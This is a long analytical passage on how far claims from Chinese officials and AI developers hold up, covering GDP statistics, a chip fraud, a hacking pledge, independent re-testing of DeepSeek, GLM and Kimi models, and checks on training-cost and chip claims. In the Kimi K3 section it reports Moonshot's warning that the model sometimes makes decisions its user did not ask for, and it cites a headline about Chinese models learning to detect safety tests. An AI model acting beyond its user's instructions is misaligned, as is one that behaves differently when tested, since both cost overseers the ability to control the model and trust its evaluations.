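None of this supports the view that China's growth was fictional. In 2001 the economist Thomas Rawski argued that the economy might have grown by 2% a year or less between 1997 and 2001, when the official rate was 7.1%. By 2008 he and a co-author described the data as generally accurate, according to Clark and colleagues. The evidence can reasonably be read as showing that official figures overstated growth by about one percentage point a year in the mid-2010s. Economists would consider that a serious error,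 but it is much smaller than many sceptics had expected.

### A fake chip and two missing supercomputers

In February 2003 Chen Jin, a dean at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, presented Hanxin-1, a signal-processing chip that he said his team had designed. Shanghai's city government hosted the launch, and a panel of prominent Chinese engineers vouched for the chip. Chen later received more than 100 million yuan in public money for Hanxin-1 and its successors. In January 2006 an anonymous post on a Tsinghua University message board accused him of taking Motorola chips and having the markings ground off. A government investigation found serious fraud, and the university dismissed him that May.

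The fraud lasted almost three years, even though an independent laboratory could have examined the physical chip. The experts who endorsed the chip had relied on a demonstration by Chen's team, and the officials who backed it wanted a Chinese chip to celebrate. But Chinese authorities did confirm the fraud and make it public. This kind of deception also happens outside China. The American company Theranos raised more than $700 million from investors with false claims about its blood-testing technology.

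China left a supercomputing success out of the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest machines based on results that their owners choose to submit. Chinese computers held first place from 2013 to 2017. In May 2022 the American machine Frontier became the first on the list to reach exascale, or a billion billion calculations per second. Specialists had already been reporting for months that two Chinese machines, one in Wuxi and one in Tianjin, had passed that mark in 2021, but their owners had not submitted results for either.

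The best public evidence came from Chinese scientists. In November 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for a simulation run on the new Sunway machine in Wuxi. The team reported a speed above one exaflop, but at a lower numerical precision than the TOP500 test requires. The result showed that China had a machine of roughly this class, though not where it would have ranked. Anyone who relied on the TOP500 list alone would have underestimated China's progress. Jack Dongarra, who helped found the list, has linked China's silence to American sanctions. The US government had restricted exports to several Chinese supercomputing centres in April 2021, and a new record would have drawn more attention to their suppliers.

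### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack, or knowingly support hacking, to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. American officials had signaled beforehand that they were preparing sanctions. Many observers expected China to ignore the agreement, since Beijing had always denied doing this.

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published *Red Line Drawn*, a study of 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China. The number of networks they were breaking into had fallen from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. FireEye sold protection against hackers, so reporting a drop in attacks went against its commercial interest. But it could count only the intrusions it detected, so the count would also have fallen if the hackers had become better at avoiding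 detection.

The drop is hard to credit to the promise because FireEye dated its start to mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. FireEye pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and to American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese military officers in May 2014. Xi may have promised to stop something his government was already cutting back for other reasons.

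The restraint didn't last, according to the US government. The US Trade Representative reported in 2018 that China was still hacking American companies for commercial gain. That December, American prosecutors charged two men with a long hacking campaign against technology firms and said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Britain also accused China of breaking a similar promise that Xi had made to it in October 2015. China denied the accusations, and no court has tried the two men. The Trade Representative's report was also the legal basis for tariffs on Chinese goods, so the office had reason to present a strong case. Even so, the British statement and the detail in the indictment make it likely that China broke the promise within about three years.

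The wording left room for dispute. It banned theft meant to give companies a competitive advantage but allowed spying for national security, and the same stolen aircraft design could serve either purpose. Outsiders can often detect a network break-in but can rarely tell its purpose. Promises about military AI are even harder to check, because private security companies can't watch for violations the way they watch for hacking.

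### How far this record applies to AI

The lesson that probably transfers best to AI is to consider whether outsiders can check a claim. In *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (Harris School of Public Policy, 2022), an interview, the economist says that autocracies avoid inflating figures that third parties can validate, such as international trade, but exaggerate public investment and government spending, which outsiders can't easily confirm. Outsiders can likewise check an open-weight model's score on a public benchmark, but they can't easily confirm a company's statement that it tested its model for dangerous abilities before release.

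The provincial figures also show why one discount shouldn't be applied to every source. Marking down every province by the national average would have cut Guangdong's figures too much and Liaoning's too little. There is likewise no good reason to assume that DeepSeek, MiniMax and a city government's press office are equally reliable.

Other parts of the record are a poor guide to claims about AI. Provincial officials report to superiors who decide on promotions and have limited means of checking the figures. The statistics bureau also controls the evidence. It restricted researchers' access to its survey data on individual firms after 2007. In the discussion of Chen and colleagues' paper, the economist Eswar Prasad recalled that when a former senior official gave the State Council his own growth estimates, the bureau wrote to tell him that no other institution could legally collect GDP data.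 A company that publishes a model's weights gives up that kind of control, because outsiders can test what the model can do. The comparison with provincial GDP better fits the company's claims about training costs and unpublished safety tests, which outsiders can't check as easily.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate for Chinese official statements from these cases. Seven years of inflated growth figures from the same bureaus reflect one persistent habit and shouldn't count as seven separate failures. The sample also includes only claims that somebody was able to check. Officials may be more careful with such claims, in which case the record makes Chinese statements look more reliable than they are. But scandals such as Hanxin become famous while thousands of accurate statements go unnoticed, which has the opposite effect. Determining which effect is larger would require a list of all the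 claims officials made.

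## Re-running the models to test capability claims

American government testers downloaded DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, repeated some of the developers' measurements, and got matching scores. On tests the government chose, both models scored well below the American models that the developers had compared them with. The published scores were therefore probably accurate, but they made the models look closer to the frontier than they were at other kinds of work.

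### How an outside laboratory checks a score

CAISI downloads a Chinese model's weights from Hugging Face and runs them on cloud servers it controls. It avoids the developer's online service so that the developer can't see the questions or swap in a better model for the test. The testers copy the developer's recommended settings, such as how much randomness to allow in the answers and how long the model may reason before it replies, because wrong settings can lower a model's score by a lot. For GLM-5.2, which had two versions of the weights, CAISI chose the more compressed one because Z.ai seemed to be serving that version to its users.

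Next, the testers try to reproduce one of the developer's published results. CAISI (2026) matched DeepSeek's score for V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions that most non-experts get wrong. It also matched Z.ai's scores for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. A match makes it unlikely that a faulty installation caused low scores on other tests, but doesn't rule it out, because multiple-choice questions don't test whether the model can use software tools properly.

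In tests of programming and hacking, the model works through a harness, a program that carries out the model's commands and shows it the results. A harness that suits one model may limit another's performance, so CAISI uses the same simple one for every model. It also gives each model the same budget of weighted tokens. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each token it reads, including repeats, counts as 0.02, and each new token it reads adds another 0.23. A model that writes 400,000 tokens and reads 10 million, of which 1 million are new, has used 830,000 of the 1 million weighted tokens allowed on PortBench.

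The testers can then run benchmarks that the developer didn't pick. Testers could cherry-pick too, but CAISI says it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek launched V4 Pro in April 2026 with a technical report that compared it with American models. On the benchmarks in that report, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. On its own suite, CAISI found that V4 performed like GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. The suite covers five fields, and these are the percentages that each model scored:

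| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90 | 87 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74 | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97 | 90 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96 | 92 | 94 | 99 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 74 | 73 | 79 | 81 |
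| PortBench (programming, held-out) | 44 | 41 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32 | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract puzzles, held-out) | 46 | no result | 63 | 79 |

V4 scores close to GPT-5.5 on most of the public tests but more than 30 points behind on both held-out ones. One possible reason is that V4's training data included material from the public tests.

The scores of GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, make contamination a less convincing explanation. It matched V4 on the public SWE-Bench Verified, and its score dropped by almost the same amount on PortBench. If V4's public score came mainly from memorised answers, V4 should have dropped further, unless the American model had memorised as many. V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a public set of hacking puzzles, although CAISI ran only some of the puzzles and estimated the full score.

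The difficulty of the tests probably explains more of the pattern. Every model in the table scored at least 90% on the three mathematics sets, so these sets can hardly distinguish a good model from an excellent one. OpenAI, which developed SWE-Bench Verified, said in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's tasks in training and that many of the tasks OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

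DeepSeek's own public assessment at launch was consistent with a lag of three to six months, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. That is longer than its selected benchmarks implied but shorter than CAISI's estimate. Taking DeepSeek's description of the gap at face value would therefore have misled a reader less than looking only at its scores.

CAISI's tests also supported the claim that V4 is cheap. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model close enough in both price and ability. On tasks that both models solved, V4 was cheaper in five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. The price list alone wouldn't have shown this, because DeepSeek charged more than OpenAI for new input and less for output, so the cost of a job depended on how much of each it used.

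### From test scores to a single gap

CAISI combines its benchmarks with a method from educational testing called item response theory. When students sit different exams, their average marks aren't directly comparable, because some exams are harder than others. The method estimates the students' abilities and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as a question.

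In the simplest version, which CAISI uses, each model has one ability θ and each task has one difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The odds that a model solves a task (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. If two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results.

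CAISI reports ability in points, and every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and V4 has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times as high (3^(460/200)). On a task that V4 solves half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5's odds are 12.5 to 1, so it should solve the task about 93% of the time.

The same gap in ability can look much smaller on easy tasks than on hard ones. On tasks where V4 succeeds 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99% of the time, a difference a buyer might never notice. On tasks where V4 succeeds 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 58% of the time. A developer can therefore make a large gap look trivial by publishing accurate results only from easy benchmarks.

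A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks also makes the gap look smaller. Suppose V4 solves half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for a score of 50%. GPT-5.5 would then score about 79%, instead of the 93% expected if all tasks were equally hard. The actual scores on PortBench (44% for V4 and 78% for GPT-5.5) and ARC-AGI-2 (46% and 79%) are close to this example.

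Each of the two ability estimates has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, GPT-5.5's success rate on a task that V4 solves half the time is between about 91% and 94%. This range assumes that the statistical model is right, but its main assumption, that each AI system has a single ability, is crude. V4 nearly matches GPT-5.5 in mathematics and is far behind in hacking. The overall figure therefore depends on CAISI's decision to count its five fields equally. The gap would be much smaller for mathematics alone and larger for security work.

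Opus 4.6, which DeepSeek compared with V4, has 999 points, so it should solve three-quarters of the tasks that V4 solves half the time. GPT-5.4 mini has 749, and its margin of error overlaps with V4's.

### GLM-5.2

CAISI published Z.ai's two claims about GLM-5.2's coding alongside its own results. It agreed with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, and found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model overall when it came out.

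The tests gave less support to Z.ai's other claim, that GLM-5.2 ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, a difference of about three times the combined standard error and so unlikely to be due to chance. CAISI found that even the older Opus 4.6 was significantly better than GLM-5.2 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 was also no better on that benchmark than V4 Pro, released two months earlier.

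Z.ai could reply that it meant standard benchmarks and models that use similar numbers of tokens. CAISI gave every model the same maximum budget, but they may not have used the same amount. The claim may well be true on the tests Z.ai had in mind. But a company choosing a model to rewrite its software would have taken it to be about programming in general, and for that purpose the claim was too favorable.

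In science and mathematics, GLM-5.2 was roughly level with Opus 4.8. Overall, CAISI put it on a par with GPT-5.2, from December 2025, so it was about six months behind. It did relatively well at hacking, which Z.ai had said nothing about. Its ability there was similar to that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, so it was about four months behind.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot was more modest when it launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) concedes that the model trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and that users will notice the difference. It also warns that K3 sometimes makes decisions its user didn't ask for. These admissions are credible because they could drive customers away.

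Moonshot also said K3 was "consistently outperforming other tested models", but its own results table doesn't quite support this. Claude Opus 4.8 beat K3 by 49.8 to 43.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and also did better on Toolathlon, a test of using software tools. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on most of the other benchmarks, so "usually outperforming" would have been accurate.

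The notes to the table show how hard it is to compare figures from different runs. For several coding tests, Moonshot ran K3 in its own Kimi Code harness and copied its rivals' scores from other companies' websites. The harness hardly mattered on DeepSWE, one of these tests, where K3 scored 67.5 in Moonshot's harness and 67.3 in another. Who runs the test can matter more. On SWE-Marathon, Moonshot copied Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 but ran Opus 4.8 itself, and GLM-5.2's score was about a third of Opus's, compared with half in Z.ai's own figures.

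Independent results mostly fit Moonshot's overall description. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own benchmarks, ranked K3 as comparable with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also found a weakness missing from Moonshot's table. K3's hallucination rate on its test of factual knowledge was 51%, up from 39% for the previous Kimi model. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers on Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, preferred K3 to every leading American model for designing web pages and other interfaces. These votes measure which answers people prefer, and those aren't always correct.

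K3 did less well on abstract puzzles. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, tests models on puzzles that it keeps mostly private. ARC Prize's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest set, and 60.4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Both were records for an open-weight model. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, Claude Fable 5 had scored 98.5% and 89.2% in June, so K3 trailed it by 4 points on the older test and about 29 points on the newer one. Some American models did worse than K3. Grok 4.5, which ARC Prize lists under the same date, scored 52.6% on ARC-AGI-2.

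K3 lagged furthest behind the leading models at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced AI, studied K3's hacking ability jointly with CAISI. In ExploitBench, a model gets a known flaw in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser and has to build an attack that exploits it. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models managed to run arbitrary code on the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did so in none.

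The two institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best models did so in six or seven. The network had no defenders, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against a well-guarded company.

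Moonshot's launch table had no hacking benchmarks, so the study didn't contradict any score Moonshot had published. It did show that the claim of "outperforming other tested models" couldn't be extended to hacking. In CAISI's earlier report, Opus 4.8 scored 38% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41%, both better than K3. One suggested reason for such uneven results is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

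The institutes called their assessment preliminary. They published it four days before the weights were due and ran only some of their usual tests because of how K3 was hosted. They estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, noted that the institutes didn't name the American models behind the average, which makes the comparison hard for others to repeat. Private testers got a similar result with a copy of K3 they ran themselves. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve anything in the security company's set of multi-stage attacks, which closed models had begun to solve early in 2026. K3 solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set.

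An earlier Moonshot model had shown the same pattern. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it reported higher scores than GPT-5 on Humanity's Last Exam (44.9% to 41.7%) and a web research test, according to Mint's *What is Kimi AI?*. CAISI then ran the model on other benchmarks. The model beat GPT-5 on one mathematics set and came within about three points of it on GPQA, but scored 40% on a set of hacking challenges where GPT-5 scored 73.5%. CAISI judged the model only a modest improvement over DeepSeek's V3.1.

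### Testers from a rival government

CAISI is part of the US government, which is trying to keep American AI companies ahead of China's. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* notes that CAISI's first DeepSeek report, in September 2025, came out of President Trump's AI Action Plan, which orders federal evaluations of foreign AI. The press release, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, had an unfriendly tone and announced that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI "likely has its own political agenda".

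Inventing results would be risky for CAISI, because anyone can download the same weights and repeat its public tests. Bias is more likely to affect which tests it runs and which findings it puts first. For example, it disabled the outer safeguards of American models in its hacking tests. This is a sensible way to measure the most a model can do, but customers get the models with safeguards on, so the gap between the products on sale may be smaller than the published one.

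CAISI has also published findings that don't suit Washington. It reported that V4 was usually cheaper than its closest American equivalent, seven months after criticising DeepSeek on cost, and that the best open-weight model in the world was probably Chinese. British officials shared responsibility for the K3 results, though Britain is an American ally. ARC Prize and Irregular, which are outside government, also found that Chinese models fell furthest behind on the hardest tasks. Political pressure on CAISI could not easily have produced all of these results.

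Nobody outside CAISI can rerun PortBench, because CAISI hasn't released it, though it promised a detailed description in its V4 report. But two public tests also point to a large gap. V4 and GLM-5.2 trailed the leading models badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, as did GLM-5.2 and K3 on ExploitBench.

Even on public tests, scores vary slightly from one run to the next. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report and 24.4% in the joint study two weeks later. A three-point difference between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is more capable, whoever reports it.

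### How many months behind

Testers often express the gap as a lag, the time since the Americans released a model of the same ability. The estimates for models from the first half of 2026 range widely:

| Basis of the estimate | Chinese model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's selected benchmarks, as CAISI read them | V4 Pro | about 2 |
| DeepSeek's own assessment, as The Next Web reported it | V4 Pro | 3 to 6 |
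| UK AISI | V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, hacking only | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| CAISI, overall | V4 Pro | about 8 |

The British figure comes from NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, which adds that the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute with its own index of capabilities, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023.

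The testers disagree more about the trend. CAISI's chart in May showed the gap widening, while Artificial Analysis's index showed it holding roughly steady, as The Decoder pointed out. UK AISI thought it was shrinking. They disagree partly because they measure different things. CAISI gives a lot of weight to hacking and abstract puzzles, where American models are furthest ahead, and UK AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones. The result also depends on the date, because the gap shrinks when a strong Chinese model comes out and grows again with the next American release.

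Most outside estimates for the first half of 2026 put the lag between four and eight months. That is at least twice what DeepSeek's selected benchmarks implied, but still short for a technology whose best models change every few weeks.

### The claim that China had matched Anthropic

The boldest claim about GLM-5.2 came from an American newspaper, the Wall Street Journal, which ran the headline "China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race" in June 2026. The comparison was with Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. In the article itself, the Journal reported only that Chinese systems had matched Mythos "in some cybersecurity scenarios". It cited security researchers who thought GLM-5.2 could find software flaws as well as the latest American models but lagged in other tasks. The trade press repeated the narrower claim. SecureWorld's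 *Alert*, for example, was about finding bugs.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied in *WSJ Article Claiming China Has Matched Anthropic Is Obvious Nonsense*. He accepted that GLM-5.2 could find most of the flaws that Mythos could if somebody pointed it at the right code. In his view, Mythos was special because it could search large amounts of code on its own and combine several flaws into a working attack. A test that shows a model the relevant code leaves out the hardest part of the job.

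CAISI's results, published in July, supported him. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, against 21.4% for GLM-5.2, and 65.6% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, against 39.3%. The headline was wrong, but neither Z.ai nor the Chinese government had written it. The same article did repeat a claim by the Chinese security firm 360 that its new tool Tulongfeng was comparable to Mythos at finding bugs. Mowshowitz saw no reason to believe that claim without evidence.

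By late September the claim would have been less far-fetched. Anthropic's own security researchers gave the next Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, 100 tasks from a private benchmark on attacking compiled programs. GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%, according to their results as quoted in Willison's *111 posts tagged “ai-in-china”*. GLM-5.2 had never succeeded. With so few successes, the difference between 4% and 6% could easily be chance. Anthropic has mixed interests, since it competes with Z.ai but also argues that the spread of such abilities is dangerous. Z.ai's own figures still had GLM-5.3 well behind a newer Anthropic model, Mythos 5, at building attacks, with 54.4% against 78.0% on ExploitBench, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

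### Newer models with fewer outside tests

Outside testing of later models has been patchy, but claims about GLM-5.3's coding ability have some early support. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense* reports that the model ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5, on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects.

Alibaba has reportedly claimed that Qwen3.8-Max, its largest model, matches Claude Fable 5. ARC Prize's list, which runs to 20 November 2026, has only one result for this generation of Qwen. It is for Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2, less than half of Fable 5's score. But that model has about one-ninetieth as many parameters as Qwen3.8-Max, so its score is a poor guide to the larger model's performance. Alibaba's claim is best treated as unverified until someone publishes a test of Qwen3.8-Max on tasks that Alibaba didn't choose.

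Moonshot has a stronger case for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October. On Moonshot's own benchmarks, the model is about level with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Willison reports that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its index, second to Opus 5.5 (58) and ahead of Astra (53). That is the best independent result so far for a Chinese claim to have reached the frontier. But Artificial Analysis had also rated K3 highly, and K3 then did poorly on ARC-AGI-2 and in the hacking tests. ARC Prize had not listed K3.1 Pro by 20 November.

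Moonshot also claimed to have limited K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. It said it had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, and that the model scored 81.0% on an internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the precautions. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* notes that nobody had verified these results. Outsiders can measure how well the published model hacks, but they can't measure the reduction unless Moonshot gives them the other version. Here the company had a motive to understate what its model can do, since governments were worried about AI-driven attacks and China had just proposed export controls on some hacking tools.

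DeepSeek's latest model has had a stricter test. The October version of V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. CAISI measured about the same score for GPT-5.5 in the spring, although the two organisations calculate it differently. V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, where a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on that test in July, and the best American models have since passed 97%, at least one of them with software adapted to it.

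Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 in late November without releasing its weights, and promised to release them after further work on safety. Developers who publish weights weeks after launch get press coverage before anyone can check the model properly.

### American developers' scores

American companies have also published scores that misled people. In April 2025 Meta advertised that its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick had come second on the voting site now called Arena. Meta had submitted an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came 32nd when the site ranked it. In December 2024 OpenAI said that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the version that OpenAI released the following April and got about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version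 and used more computing power.

Meta's case was arguably worse than anything re-testing has found in DeepSeek's or Z.ai's reports, because the score came from a model the public couldn't get. CAISI used weights anyone can download, and it reproduced the Chinese scores it tried to reproduce. But these cases are too few to show which country's developers exaggerate more. CAISI also tests American models for comparison in these reports, but it doesn't check those results against what OpenAI and Anthropic claimed.

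## Checking claims about training cost, chips and copied outputs

Outsiders can test a finished model, but they can't rerun its training. They can check a developer's claims about cost, hardware or data by testing whether its figures are consistent with each other and by looking for evidence elsewhere, such as in dismantled chips, court cases, a rival's server logs or financial accounts.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

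The best-known claim of this kind concerns DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this from 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Nvidia designed the H800, a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips, to comply with the first US export controls.

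Almost all of that time, 2.664 million hours, went into pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Engineers estimate the work with a rule of thumb of about six arithmetic operations for each parameter (one of the numbers inside the model) and each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so only those count. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

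6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

If training took 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip would have averaged about 343 trillion operations a second. That is about 35% of the H800's top speed in BF16, a common number format for training. Well-run training usually reaches about 30% to 45%, so the claimed hours are plausible. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in a more compact format that doubles the chip's top speed.

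For comparison, training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). Llama uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, and Meta reported training it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives about 341 trillion operations a second for each chip, almost exactly DeepSeek's rate. DeepSeek's reported chip hours were lower because its model needed less than a tenth of the arithmetic, not because it claimed to get more work out of each chip than Meta did.

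*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar result with a different formula, which predicted about 2.5 million hours for a model like V3. Other developers' figures also make DeepSeek's total look less surprising. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists chip-hours for several open-weight models, and two of them appear here beside V3 and Llama, all priced at DeepSeek's $2 an hour:

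| Model | Developer | Chip-hours (millions) | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 2.1 | $4.2 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2.8 | $5.6 million |
| Apertus-70B | Swiss public institutions | about 6 | $12 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 30.8 | $62 million |

The weak point in this check is the number of training tokens, which comes from DeepSeek alone, whereas anyone can count V3's parameters in the published weights. If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens as it reported, the training would have cost about $11 million. That would be a serious misstatement, though V3 would still have been cheap. For the cost to reach $50 million, DeepSeek would have needed well over 100 trillion tokens, far more than any developer had reported using at the time.

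### How a training run became a total

The $5.6 million covers only the final training run. In the same paragraph as the figure, DeepSeek said it had excluded earlier research and trial runs on the model's architecture, algorithms and data. That would include any failed attempts before the final run. The figure also leaves out salaries and, because it uses a rental price, the cost of buying the chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, the 2,048 chips in the cluster would have cost about $61 million.

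Many people who repeated the figure did not mention what it excluded. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, partly because investors thought DeepSeek had shown that leading models no longer needed expensive hardware. Semafor's *Why Jensen Huang was right to warn about China’s AI capabilities* later compared a $4.6 million training cost for a Moonshot model with "the billions spent by US competitors", which sets the cost of one training run against the spending of whole companies. Moonshot's founders told users on Reddit that the $4.6 million was not an official figure, and that research and experiments made the true cost hard to calculate.

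In January 2025, SemiAnalysis, the American firm that also audited Chinese safety disclosures, estimated DeepSeek's total spending at about $1.6 billion for servers and another $944 million to run them. It thought DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek. The servers would be used for years to train many models and do work for the fund, so some commentators were also wrong to treat the $1.6 billion as the "real" cost of V3. SemiAnalysis relied on unnamed sources, and DeepSeek has not confirmed the estimate.

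A final training run is a small part of American developers' spending too. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, most of it on experiments and unreleased models. V3 is more fairly compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. On those figures, DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper than an American equivalent, but not hundreds of times cheaper.

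DeepSeek disclosed more in September 2025, when its peer-reviewed paper on R1 appeared in *Nature*. The paper put the cost at $294,000, based on 147,000 chip-hours at the same $2 per chip-hour. This covered only the extra training that turned V3 into a reasoning model, so the two stages together cost about $5.9 million. In the supplementary material, DeepSeek also acknowledged, apparently for the first time, that it owned Nvidia A100 chips and had used them for early experiments on smaller models.

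MiniMax invited the same misunderstanding with its M1 model. It reported a cost of about $0.53 million for three weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, on 512 H800 chips. Before that, MiniMax had trained an existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens. M1 uses about 46 billion parameters per token, so by the rule of thumb the earlier training took 2.1 × 10^24 operations. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, it would have cost about $3.4 million, six times the advertised figure, not counting the cost of training the original model.

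### Which chips the developers used

The calculation for V3 can't show which chips DeepSeek used, because the H100 and the H800 have the same top speed in BF16. The technical report contains better evidence. It describes elaborate work to keep chips busy while data moved between them, which makes most sense for a company limited to the H800's slower connections. Engineers elsewhere have studied and reused some of these methods. Inventing a story about hardware would have been much easier than writing working software designed around the H800's limits. But the evidence covers only the final run, and DeepSeek could have used other chips for research.

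American officials have made stronger claims. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of H100s despite the export controls, and had tried to get chips through shell companies in South-East Asia. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026 another senior official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model in Inner Mongolia on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer generation. Both officials spoke anonymously, and neither published any evidence. Nvidia isn't neutral, since it wants permission to sell more chips in China.

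The allegation against Moonshot has a named source but no more public evidence. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that the company had acquired servers with GB300 chips, a Blackwell product, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Quartz, 2026). China-based companies can't buy such servers without an American licence, but renting time on chips in another country didn't necessarily break the rules. Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* reports that the Commerce Department has opened a formal investigation into Chinese firms' access to such chips. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* reports that a Chinese spokesperson in Washington called the claims unsubstantiated, but it found no statement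 from Moonshot.

The claim about Thailand fits the general reliance on offshore hardware that Graylin and colleagues described, but that doesn't prove the company did the same.

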